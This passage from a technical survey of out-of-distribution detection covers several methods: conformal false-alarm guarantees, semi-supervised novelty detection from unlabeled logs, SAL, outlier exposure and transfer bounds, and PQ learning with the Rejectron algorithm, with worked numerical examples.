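Conformal methods can guarantee a false-alarm rate without any reference to volume. The developer trains a score on some ID data, with higher values for more unusual inputs, and sets aside n further ID inputs for calibration. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, give the conformal p-value of a new input as

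p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score)/(n + 1).

With 999 calibration inputs, a detector that flags p-values of at most 0.01 flags an input when no more than nine calibration scores are at least as high as the input's own. If the new input is ID, its score and the calibration scores are 1,000 values in random order, so it is among the ten highest with probability at most 1%. This holds for any score and any ID distribution, as long as the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Exchangeability may fail if, for example, a camera ages after calibration.

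The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. If scores never tie, the rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. A developer who wants more certainty can flag an input only when at most four calibration scores are at least as high as the input's score. The false-alarm rate is then below 1% for about 97% of calibration sets.

A detector with a limited false-alarm rate can still miss every outlier. Suppose ID inputs are standard normal and the detector flags inputs with large |x|. If every outlier is exactly 0, it misses them all. A score chosen at random misses about 99% of outliers wherever they are. The false-alarm guarantee holds for both scores.

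Gao and colleagues apply conformal calibration to their ellipsoids, which keeps the average false-alarm rate below the chosen limit for any exchangeable data. If the data are also independent, the volume guarantee relative to the best ball still holds.

### Testing many inputs at once

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms if outliers are rare. Among 10,000 inputs with 100 outliers, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 99 false alarms, so even if a detector catches every outlier, about half the inputs it flags are false alarms.

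The false discovery rate is the average share of flagged inputs that are ID, with the share counted as zero if the detector flags nothing. To keep this rate at or below c, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most c·k/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set. Marandon and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Bates and others that the guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence.

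For c = 10%, flagging 100 of the 10,000 inputs requires p-values of at most 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 calibration inputs. If all 100 outliers score above the whole calibration set, about ten ID inputs typically do too, and the procedure flags roughly 110 inputs, of which 9% are ID. If only 50 outliers score that high, the procedure usually flags nothing, because flagging them and the ten or so ID inputs would require p-values of at most 0.0006. A larger calibration set would solve this problem.

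A detector that flags nothing also satisfies the guarantee, so detecting outliers still depends on a good score. Marandon and colleagues' method, AdaDetect, also uses the unlabeled test inputs to train the score and still controls the false discovery rate.

### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability compares a learner with the best detector for the outliers that actually occur. A false-alarm guarantee does not involve outliers, and a volume guarantee covers only outliers that follow μ or are not much more concentrated than μ. In the earlier example, ID inputs were equally likely to be any of ten points, and all outliers fell on one of those points. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a detector can flag exactly one point.

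If μ is uniform over the ten points, all sets of nine points have the same volume, 0.9, and the detector may accept any of them. If the outliers' location is random, its average miss rate is 90%. But for any given location, the detector that flags the right point misses no outliers, and the other nine miss all of them. The learner cannot tell from ID data which detector is right. This is a failure under the definition of learnability, even though all ten detectors satisfy the guarantees on false alarms and volume.

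## How much does unlabeled data containing outliers help?

In the example with ten equally likely ID points and all outliers at one of them, a learner could not tell from ID data which point to flag, but it can from a log of unlabeled inputs from actual use. If 20% of the logged inputs are outliers, the outlier point makes up 28% of the log and every other point makes up 8%. A few hundred inputs are enough to see the difference.

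In the general setting, the learner has a clean ID sample and an unlabeled sample. An unknown fraction π of the unlabeled inputs comes from the outlier distribution and the rest from the ID distribution. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) proved that a learner can approach the best detector at any chosen false-alarm rate, even if ID data and outliers overlap. The result extends *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009).

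### Separating the two samples

The unlabeled inputs have density f_mix = (1 − π)·f_in + π·f_out. Dividing by f_in gives

f_mix/f_in = (1 − π) + π·f_out/f_in.

If π is above zero, f_mix/f_in rises whenever f_out/f_in rises, so the two ratios rank all inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector with the fewest misses at a given false-alarm rate flags the inputs with the highest f_out/f_in. These also have the highest f_mix/f_in, so the learner can find them without knowing π, by training a classifier to tell the unlabeled sample from the clean one. The classifier treats every unlabeled input as an outlier, even if most are ID, but this doesn't change the ranking because the ID inputs in the unlabeled sample follow the same distribution as the clean sample.

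This works even for outliers in the middle of the ID data. Suppose ID inputs are standard normal and outliers are uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. A detector that flags low-density inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate flags |x| > 1.96, so it misses every outlier. If outliers make up 10% of the log (π = 0.1), the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 contains 4% of the clean sample but 14% of the log. A detector that flags inputs between −0.063 and 0.063 catches every outlier at the same false-alarm rate.

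AdaDetect, the method of Marandon and colleagues, relies on the same ranking. It sets aside part of the clean sample for calibration, adds it to the unlabeled test inputs, and trains a classifier to separate this pool from the remaining clean data. Because the training does not distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs, the conformal p-values stay valid however poor the classifier is. The drawback is that the calibration inputs lower the share of outliers in the pool. If 100 of 1,000 test inputs are outliers, adding 1,000 calibration inputs halves their share to 5%.

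### Recovering the miss rate

If a fraction π of the log is outliers, a detector with false-alarm rate f that catches a fraction c of them flags a share (1 − π)·f + π·c of the log. Suppose π is 10%, f is 5%, and the detector flags 10% of the log. False alarms account for 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% of the log, so the remaining flagged items, 5.5% of the log, must be outliers. The detector therefore catches 5.5/10 = 55% of the outliers, and its miss rate is 45%.

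A developer can compare detectors with the same false-alarm rate by checking which one flags more of the log, but calculating their miss rates requires knowing π. In the example, the detector would catch 88% of outliers if π were 0.06, but only 15% if π were 0.5.

### Why rare outliers need more data

Solving for c means dividing by π, which magnifies every error. In a log of 10,000 inputs with 10% flagged, the flagged share has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With π = 0.1, the standard error of the estimated share of outliers caught is 3 points. With π = 0.01, a detector that catches 55% of outliers flags 5.5% of the log, and the standard error of the estimate is 23 points. Errors in the false-alarm rate f matter just as much. If f is 5.2% instead of the assumed 5%, the estimate at π = 0.01 is off by another 20 points.

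Blanchard and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for learning. For a class of VC dimension V, with n unlabeled and m clean inputs, the learner's miss rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

(1/π)·(√((V·ln n + ln(1/δ))/n) + √((V·ln m + ln(1/δ))/m)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The false-alarm rate may also exceed its target by an amount that shrinks with the sample size. If outliers become ten times rarer, the bound requires about 100 times as much data of both kinds. One sample size is enough for every pair of distributions if π has a known minimum.

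### When can the learner identify π?

Some problems that are not learnable from ID data alone become learnable once the learner can identify π. In an earlier example, ID inputs were 1 or 2 with equal probability, every outlier was 2, and no learner could succeed without knowing π. If 45% of the inputs in the log are 1s, then (1 − π)/2 = 0.45, so π = 0.1, and the best detector for that π accepts both 1 and 2.

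This calculation relies on knowing that outliers are never 1. Otherwise, the same log could come from a mixture with π = 0.5, in which 40% of outliers are 1 and the rest are 2. The best detector would then flag 2, and no amount of unlabeled data would let us distinguish the two cases.

Some outliers may follow exactly the ID distribution, and counting them as ID changes π without changing the log. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define π as the smallest outlier share that explains the difference between the two samples. This equals the true share if f_out/f_in comes arbitrarily close to zero somewhere in the ID data. Disjoint supports are sufficient for this but not necessary. For example, if ID inputs are standard normal, outliers with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 meet the condition because f_out/f_in approaches zero for increasingly negative inputs. Outliers with mean 0 and standard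 deviation 2 do not, since f_out/f_in is never below 1/2. If they make up 20% of the log, π is only 10%.

The fraction π of outliers in the log is easy to estimate if we know a region that contains none. If 30% of ID inputs but only 27% of the log fall in that region, then 1 − π = 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, so outliers make up 10% of the log.

Without such knowledge, the data still give a lower bound on π. A detector can flag at most 100% of the outliers, so the one that flags 5% of ID inputs and 10% of the log implies that π is at least (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or 5.3%. Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a confidence bound that holds for any distributions, and prove that no useful upper bound of this kind exists for continuous data. For instance, outliers might follow the ID distribution except that they never fall in a region containing one in a million ID inputs. A log of a few thousand inputs would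 then look the same whether π is 0 or 1. A developer can therefore show that a log contains outliers but cannot rule them out.

If π is unknown and no perfect detector exists, a learner cannot always approach the lowest combined risk in its class. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) proves that it can come within a factor of max(π, 1 − π)/min(π, 1 − π) of that risk, and that no learner can guarantee a smaller factor. The learner can achieve this by minimising the false-alarm rate plus the share of the log that the detector accepts. This sum equals (1 − π) + π·(R_in + R_out), so minimising it also minimises R_in + R_out. Any detector's combined risk lies between min(π, 1 − π) and max(π, 1 − π) times R_in + R_out, which gives the factor. At π = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the learner can approach the lowest risk, but at π = 0.1 its risk may be nine times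 the lowest in the class.

### Guaranteeing that a detector catches most outliers

If π is known, a developer can set a threshold on a fixed score so that the detector misses at most a chosen share of outliers. Let F_in(t), F_mix(t) and F_out(t) be the shares of ID inputs, logged inputs and outliers that score at most t, where higher scores are more unusual. Then

F_out(t) = (F_mix(t) − (1 − π)·F_in(t))/π,

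and F_out(t) is the miss rate at threshold t. With n inputs in each sample, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the errors in F_mix and F_in at all thresholds at once. If both are at most η, the estimated miss rate is within (2 − π)·η/π of the true one. An accuracy of five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 316,000 inputs in each sample when π is 0.1, and 35 million when π is 0.01.

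*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) studies guarantees for this problem and includes tests on much smaller samples. It reports results for a basic method and for a variant that forces the estimated distribution function to be monotone.

| Outlier share | Sample size | Basic: caught | Basic: false alarms | Monotone: caught | Monotone: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 72% | 9.5% | 97% | 56% |
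| 1% | 10,000 | 91% | 3.0% | 98% | 36% |
| 5% | 100 | 84% | 15.7% | 94% | 46% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 91% | 0.4% | 93% | 13% |

The monotone variant catches more outliers but raises many more false alarms. With 10,000 inputs, an oracle threshold has a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The basic method comes close to that rate when 5% of inputs are outliers, but has ten times as many false alarms when 1% are.

### If a perfect detector exists

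When some detector in the class makes no errors, the problem is a form of positive-and-unlabeled (PU) learning, with ID inputs as the positives. Every class of finite VC dimension is then learnable, including half-planes, which are not learnable from ID data alone. The learner picks a detector that accepts every clean example and as few logged inputs as possible. Fang and colleagues' learner for limited densities similarly minimised the volume of the accepted region, but minimising the number of accepted logged inputs instead removes the need to limit the densities.

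Mansouri and Ben-David reprove this 2002 result. For VC dimension d, reaching a combined risk of ε takes at most a constant times (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε inputs of each kind, and the learner does not need to know π. They also show that in the worst case the learner needs about d/ε clean examples, however many inputs the log contains.

The number of unlabeled inputs a learner needs depends on the claw number of the class. The claw number is the largest h such that, in some arbitrarily large sets of points, the class can flag any h points and accept the rest. Half-planes have claw number 1, because a half-plane can cut off any single point on a circle but not every pair, and no other arrangement of many points does better. If h is at least 1, the learner needs at least about h/ε unlabeled inputs, no matter how many clean inputs it has. If outliers make up just over ε of the unlabeled inputs,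 it takes about 1/ε of those inputs to see even one outlier.

A class has claw number zero if and only if it passes the intersection test, as rectangles do, so every class that fails the test needs unlabeled data.

### SAL: filtering the log before training

With neural networks, a log that is 90% ID gives a classifier many misleading labels. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, propose a method called SAL (Separate And Learn), which first removes most of the ID inputs from the log:

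1. Train an ordinary classifier on labeled ID data.
2. For each training example, compute the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would change with each weight of the network. Average these gradients to get a reference.
3. Compute a gradient for each logged input, using the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtract the reference.
4. Find the direction along which the resulting vectors have the largest sum of squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of gradients.
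5. Score each logged input by its squared projection on that direction, and keep those that score above about 95% of ID examples as candidate outliers.
6. Train a detector to separate the ID data from the candidates, while continuing to train the network on the ID classes.

The singular vector tends to point towards the outliers because large gradients dominate a sum of squares. If 90 ID inputs have vectors of length 0.1 and 10 outliers have vectors of length 1 that all point the same way, the outliers contribute 10 to the sum along their direction, and the ID inputs contribute at most 0.9. Outliers whose gradients point in many different directions are harder to find this way.

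In one test, the ID data were CIFAR-100 photographs and 10% of the log were photographs of textures. The filter kept 70% of the outliers and 3.7% of the ID inputs, so the outlier share rose from 10% to about 68%. But the remaining ID inputs are the ones with unusual gradients, not a random sample, so the density-ratio argument no longer applies exactly and SAL needs its own error bound.

### What the SAL bound requires

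Du and colleagues bound the detector's loss on ID data plus its loss on outliers. With probability at least 0.89, this sum exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

3.5·L·s/(1 − s) + 9(1 − π)·L·β·R*/(π·(1 − s)·T) + sampling error.

Here L is the largest possible loss of the detector, T is the filter's threshold, R* is the lowest possible loss of the ID classifier, and β limits how fast that classifier's gradients change with its weights. s bounds the share of outliers the filter would miss even with unlimited data. The first term accounts for these missed outliers, and the second for ID inputs that pass the filter.

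The main assumption is that, for every network with a low ID loss, the average gradient over the unlabeled data differs from the average over ID data by more than ζ. If R* is close to zero, s is zero once ζ reaches about 1.011·√π, where π is the share of outliers in the unlabeled data. Du and colleagues measured the difference for CIFAR-100 and textures and found that it met this condition at outlier shares from 5% to 100%.

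The condition is harder to meet when outliers are rare. Outliers make up only a fraction π of the log, so the difference in average gradient between the log and ID data is π times the difference between outliers and ID data. The difference between outliers and ID data must therefore be at least about 1/√π, which is 3.2 when π is 0.1 and 10 when π is 0.01.

The sampling error also grows as outliers become rarer. The part due to the size m of the log is at least of order 1/(π²·√m), so making outliers ten times rarer multiplies the required log size by 10,000, compared with 100 in Blanchard and colleagues' bound. Both parts of the error grow with the square root of the number of network parameters. Modern networks usually have many more parameters than training examples, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything. The bound identifies conditions that help the method, but cannot explain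 the low error rates in the experiments.

### Results when the outliers stay the same

Du and colleagues used half of the CIFAR training photographs as labeled ID data and the other half for the log, with π = 0.1. They tested on new images from the outlier dataset used in the log. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. WOODS is an earlier method that also trains on such a log.

| ID data and outliers | Best method without a log | WOODS | SAL |
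|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of five datasets | 10.3% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100, average of five datasets | 42.8% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 as outliers | – | 38.9% | 24.5% |

The last row is a near-OOD task, and SAL still misses about a quarter of its outliers. In the CIFAR-100 tests, most of the benefit comes from training a detector on the candidates. SAL's average miss rate there is 1.9%, compared with 33.6% when the filter's score is used directly instead of training a detector. Replacing the predicted labels with random ones raises the miss rate to 57.4%.

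Having few outliers in the unlabeled data harmed detection less than the bounds suggest. For textures, the miss rate stayed between 5.6% and 5.9% as π rose from 5% to 100%. For photographs of places, it fell from 6.2% at π = 5% to 1.3% at π = 50%. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) also presents HaloScope, which uses unlabeled outputs of language models to train a detector of false statements.

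### If the outliers change

These guarantees apply only to outliers from the same distribution as those in the log. In the example with outliers around 0, the best detector flags only inputs near 0, so it accepts a later outlier at 5. A detector that flags low-density inputs would catch it. Training on the log can therefore make a detector worse at catching new kinds of outliers.

Blanchard and colleagues describe a partial remedy, originally for logs that may contain no outliers. If π is zero, the two samples have the same distribution and a classifier can do no better than chance. They therefore add a small share of artificial points, spread uniformly over the input space, so that the detector still flags inputs in low-density regions. This also helps in the example. If artificial points between −10 and 10 make up 0.1% of the log, the density ratio is about 34 at 5 and 3.4 near 0, so the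 detector flags both places. It still accepts new outliers at 1, where ID inputs are common and the artificial points barely change the ratio.

Du and colleagues also tested SAL on kinds of outlier that were not in the log. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a varied collection of internet images as the logged outliers, SAL missed an average of 7.5% of outliers across the usual five datasets, compared with 0.7% when the log contained the same kind of outlier. The comparison is not exact, because the networks trained for 50 epochs instead of 100. The best method without a log missed 10.3%, so SAL had lost most of its advantage. In another test, with CIFAR-100 as ID data, the logged outliers were cropped Tiny ImageNet images and the test outliers were resized ones, of which SAL missed 43%.

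The ID data can change too. If a camera is used more often at night than when the developer collected the clean sample, the log will contain a larger share of night photographs, and the learner may treat them as outliers. Even if a perfect detector exists, such a shift can greatly increase the data needed. For ID data and outliers separated by a margin γ in k dimensions, Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the total sample size must be at least on the order of (1 + 1/(2γ))^(k/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1 and k = 20, this expression is about 60 million.

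Developers can retrain on newer logs, but new kinds of outliers have to appear in those logs first. If one input in 10,000 is of a new kind, a log of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none.

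## Does training on known outliers protect against new ones?

A developer without a log from actual use can still collect outliers elsewhere, for example by downloading photographs of things other than cats and dogs. The developer then trains the detector on these known outliers, hoping it will also catch different ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) showed that this often works for images and text.

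### How outlier exposure works

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about the known outliers. If p₁(x), …, p_K(x) are the softmax shares of the K classes, the classifier minimises the sum of two terms:

- the average of −ln p_y(x) over ID examples x with label y, which is the usual classification loss, and
- λ times the average of −(ln p₁(x′) + … + ln p_K(x′))/K over training outliers x′.

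The second term is lowest when all the shares are equal. In the earlier example, a horse with scores 3 and 0 passed as a cat with a share of 0.95. As a training outlier, it would add 1.55λ to the loss, compared with 0.69λ if its two scores were equal. After training, the detector still flags inputs whose largest share is low.

Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and took the training outliers from a large collection of web images, after removing any that appear in the CIFAR datasets. They then tested on other kinds of outliers. At a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the average false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier improved at detecting icons such as emojis, although its training outliers were natural images.

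### What the score estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out which classifier minimises this loss. Let f_train be the density of the training outliers and

w(x) = f_in(x)/(f_in(x) + λ·f_train(x)).

The best classifier's largest share is then

1/K + w(x)·(P(x) − 1/K),

where P(x) is the probability of the most likely class if x is ID. Since w rises with f_in/f_train, ranking by w is optimal when new outliers follow the same distribution as the training outliers. Several related methods rank by w alone, including a classifier with an extra class for outliers and an energy score trained on outliers.

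The outlier exposure score also depends on class certainty. A photograph that could equally be a cat or a dog gets the lowest possible score, 0.5, even if it resembles no training outlier. A clear photograph of a cat with w = 0.1 gets 0.55, so the detector flags the ambiguous photograph first. This ordering is wrong if the outliers stay the same, but it can help if they change, because P(x) does not depend on the training outliers.

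Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs from the OpenImages dataset as training outliers. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test outliers | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Extra class, ranking by w |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages (as in training) | 63.7% | 3.5% | 0.05% |
| Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
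| Web images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% |

Ranking by w is almost perfect on the type of outlier used in training, but on CIFAR-100 it does worse than a classifier trained without outliers. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, outlier exposure also raised the miss rate from 81% to 85%.

### A bound on misses among new outliers

The earlier bound on misses for outliers with a limited density relative to μ also works with the training outliers as μ. If the density f_new of the new outliers is at most C times f_train everywhere, then for any detector

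new miss rate ≤ C × training miss rate.

At C = 20, a detector that misses 1% of the training outliers can miss up to 20% of new ones. This could happen if the training set contains twenty kinds of outlier in equal numbers, all the detector's misses are of one kind, and every new outlier is of that kind. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% on new outliers, the developer would need a training miss rate of at most 0.05%. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 held-out training outliers with no misses.

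The training miss rate does not bound the miss rate for new outliers in regions where the training outliers have no mass. A detector can accept such a region without missing any training outlier, and then miss every new outlier that falls there. If the density limit holds for all but a share u of the new outliers, the bound becomes u plus C times the training miss rate.

A collection with more kinds of outlier leaves fewer such gaps, but each kind makes up a smaller share of it, so C can still be large. C also grows quickly with the number of features. If outliers have 100 independent features and the density ratio for each can reach 1.1, C is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The extra class's miss rate rose from 0.05% to 72%, which implies that C is at least about 1,400 for CIFAR-100 relative to OpenImages.

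### Different outliers can share the same best detector

Transfer can occur even when C is large. Suppose ID inputs are standard normal and outliers are normal with positive mean a and standard deviation 1. The ratio f_out/f_in is e^(ax − a²/2), which rises with x, so at a 5% false-alarm rate the best detector flags inputs above 1.645 for any such a.

A learner that trains on outliers with mean 3 can find this detector, which misses 9% of them. If new outliers have mean 1, the detector misses 74% of them, but no other detector with the same false-alarm rate would do better, even though C is infinite in this case. If new outliers have mean −3, the detector misses almost all of them, and training on outliers with mean 3 does not reveal this.

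*Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) gives general conditions under which two outlier distributions have the same best detector. Regions without training outliers are again a problem, because detectors can disagree there and still perform equally well in training. Kalan and Kpotufe avoid part of this problem by considering only detectors that flag everything outside the ID support, but this does not help with new outliers inside the support.

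### Why outliers near the boundary teach more

Even if the same detector is best for both training and new outliers, a learner finds it faster with some training outliers than with others. In an example from Kalan and Kpotufe, the best detector flags everything between 0 and 1, and new outliers are uniform on that interval. The training outliers have density ρx^(ρ−1), so for large ρ few of them are near the boundary at 0. A detector that flags only inputs between t and 1 misses a fraction t of new outliers but only t^ρ of the training outliers. With ρ = 3 and t = 0.1, it misses 10% of new outliers but only 0.1% of the training outliers, so the error is hard to notice in training.

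The general transfer exponent ρ is defined by a similar inequality. For detectors close to the false-alarm limit, the excess miss rate on new outliers, raised to the power ρ, must be at most a constant times the excess on training outliers. Both excesses are relative to the best detector for the training outliers. For a class of VC dimension V and n training outliers, the learner's excess over the best detector for new outliers is then of order

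Δ + (V/n)^(1/(2ρ)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Δ is the excess that remains because the two kinds of outlier have different best detectors. Without examples of the new outliers, no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case. If Δ is zero, halving the excess takes four times as much data when ρ is 1 and 64 times as much when ρ is 3.

Choosing or generating outliers close to the ID data protects against more distant ones only if the class of detectors is restricted. Suppose ID inputs fill a disc and training outliers fill a thin ring around it. If the accepted region has to be convex, it can't extend beyond the ring without including part of it. A more flexible detector can flag the ring and accept everything beyond it. Hendrycks and colleagues found a mild effect of this kind: when they gave difficult training outliers more weight, detection improved for the hardest test outliers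 but became slightly worse for noise.

### Generating outliers

Synthetic outliers are useful when no suitable collection of real ones exists, but early versions worked less well than real images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a generative network trained to produce images near the classifier's boundary. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the false-alarm rate was 32.3% without synthetic images and 37.3% with them. Fine-tuning on real web images reduced it to 11.8%.

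Other methods generate features instead of images. VOS, one of the methods in Du's thesis, estimates the distribution of each class's features and samples outliers from its low-density regions (*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025).

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose SynOOD, which generates images for fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Given a photograph of a panda, for example, a language model lists background elements such as bamboo and railings. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph around those elements, guided by the energy score of an existing classifier.

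With ImageNet as ID data, the average miss rate on four outlier datasets was 25.4% without synthetic images, 21.9% with images generated from the names of other objects, and 14.3% with SynOOD's images. Most of the benefit was for far-OOD inputs. On a separate benchmark, the far-OOD miss rate fell from 25.7% to 17.1%, but the near-OOD rate fell only from 74.7% to 71.7%. The synthetic images were meant to lie near the boundary, but images close to the ID data don't necessarily resemble the near-OOD inputs in a test.

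### Combining old outliers with a few new ones

A developer who has a few examples of the new outliers can check whether the old ones are relevant. In *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025) start with detectors that satisfy a false-alarm limit. They keep those whose loss on the new outliers is close to the lowest, then choose the one with the lowest loss on the old outliers.

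The guarantee assumes that the ID distribution stays the same, that the loss is bounded and changes gradually with the detector's score, and that the class is not too complex. With high probability, the excess loss on new outliers is then at most the smaller of

c·(A/√n_old)^(1/ρ) + 4Δ and 4A/√n_new,

where A depends on the class, the loss and the confidence level. In this version, Δ allows the best detector for new outliers a slightly higher false-alarm limit. The second bound holds even if the old outliers are irrelevant. However, with only 50 new outliers it is above the largest possible loss at any confidence level, so for small samples the evidence has to come from experiments.

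The table gives miss rates with 50 new and 2,500 old outliers. The false-alarm limit was 10% for loans and 5% for the other tasks.

| Task | New outliers only | Old outliers only | Pooled | Transfer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, first pair of regions | 29% | 40% | 39% | 26% |
| Heavy rain, second pair of regions | 26% | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Heavy rain, US and Africa | 40% | 70% | 72% | 37% |
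| Late loan payments, younger and older borrowers | 83% | 83% | 84% | 57% |
| Simulated, identical outliers | 60% | 42% | 42% | 45% |

In two of the rain tasks, training on the old and new outliers together did much worse than training on the new ones alone. The transfer method avoided this problem, but its three-point gains over training on the new outliers alone are within the reported variation between runs.

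Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to cases where the ID data change too, in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*. Their learner needs ID examples and outliers from the new setting. In rain-detection experiments with 40 of each, adding data from a related location improved its results, while adding data from an unrelated one left them about the same as training on the new location alone.

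### Recent tests with different outliers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. Detection improved on most test datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy also fell by over 10% on altered versions of the ID classes, which a developer may want it to classify correctly.

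They also trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra outlier class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the in-distribution classes. In another test, they selected the 32 feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one set of outliers. Using these directions improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

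Training on many outlier classes does not guarantee good results either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as training outliers. On other datasets, outlier exposure had an average miss rate of 69%. The paper's method reduced this to 64%, but its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.86 for outlier exposure.

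### Is this an easier problem?

Critics object that outlier exposure trains a model to classify against known outliers instead of detecting unknown ones. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of a bias towards the types of outlier seen in training, and *BootOOD* (2025) notes that even a carefully chosen collection of outliers may not match the fine distinctions in near-OOD tasks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, calls a known and labeled outlier distribution a "strong but operationally demanding assumption".

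The theory supports this objection. Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability allows any algorithm that gets no data from the actual outlier distribution. A downloaded collection of outliers unconnected to the actual ones can therefore count as part of the algorithm, so the impossibility theorems still apply. Training outliers help only with an added assumption about how new outliers relate to them, such as a limit on C or a shared best detector. Neither ID data nor the training outliers can confirm that assumption.

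But methods that don't train on outliers make assumptions too. Ranking by ID density, for example, is optimal when the outliers are uniform noise, but a varied collection of photographs is usually a better guess at what a photo classifier will receive. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, outlier exposure reduced the average miss rate on seven datasets absent from training from 53% to 15%. However, two of the seven consisted of artificial noise, and detection barely improved for CIFAR-100 images, which are more similar to CIFAR-10.

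Developers can test whether a detector's training carries over to new outliers by leaving some kinds of known outlier out of training and testing on those. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) draws its training and test outliers from different groups of datasets, since overlap would inflate the results. If the detector fails on the omitted kinds, the training collection is too narrow, but success doesn't show that the detector will catch kinds of outlier that nobody thought to collect.

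## Can a classifier reject individual test inputs with a guarantee?

A developer who can't anticipate every kind of outlier can wait until the test inputs arrive and then decide which to classify. For example, a hospital may train a classifier to label lung scans as normal or abnormal before a new disease such as COVID-19 appears. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced PQ learning for such cases. The learner uses unlabeled test inputs to choose which to reject, and it must make few errors on the rest, however different the test distribution is from the training distribution.

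### The definition of PQ learning

The learner receives n labeled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabeled inputs from a test distribution Q. An unknown function f, from a class of VC dimension d, correctly labels every input from both distributions. The labels 0 and 1 might stand for "normal" and "abnormal", for example, but they do not indicate whether an input is an outlier.

The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it accepts. For every P, Q and f, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of two rates must be at most ε:

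- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that an input from P is outside S, and
- the error rate on Q, which is the probability that an input from Q is in S and h gives it the wrong label.

The error rate is a share of all test inputs, including rejected ones. If the learner rejects 98% of test inputs, an error rate of 1% allows half of the accepted ones to have wrong labels.

### Why rejections count on P

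No learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on Q. If P and Q have disjoint supports, the training data may reveal nothing about the labels of test inputs, and the learner may have to reject them all. A low rejection rate on P is achievable, and it limits rejections on Q when the two distributions are similar:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q assign to the same set. If a tenth of test inputs come from a new source and the rest from P, the distance is at most 0.1, so a learner that rejects 1% of P rejects at most 11% of Q. A second bound applies even if P and Q are far apart. The probability that a test input is at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P and the learner rejects it is at most Λ times the learner's rejection rate on P.

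A classifier can have a low rejection rate on P and still reject most of a small group. If one group of patients makes up 1% of the training distribution, rejecting all of them adds only one percentage point to the overall rate. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such uneven rejection can be harmful, and say that collecting more diverse training data is preferable in that case.

### The Rejectron algorithm

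Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, rejects test inputs whose labels the training data leave open. It works as follows:

1. Choose a classifier h from the class that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, reject every input where the two disagree, and repeat step 2.
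4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label whatever remains.

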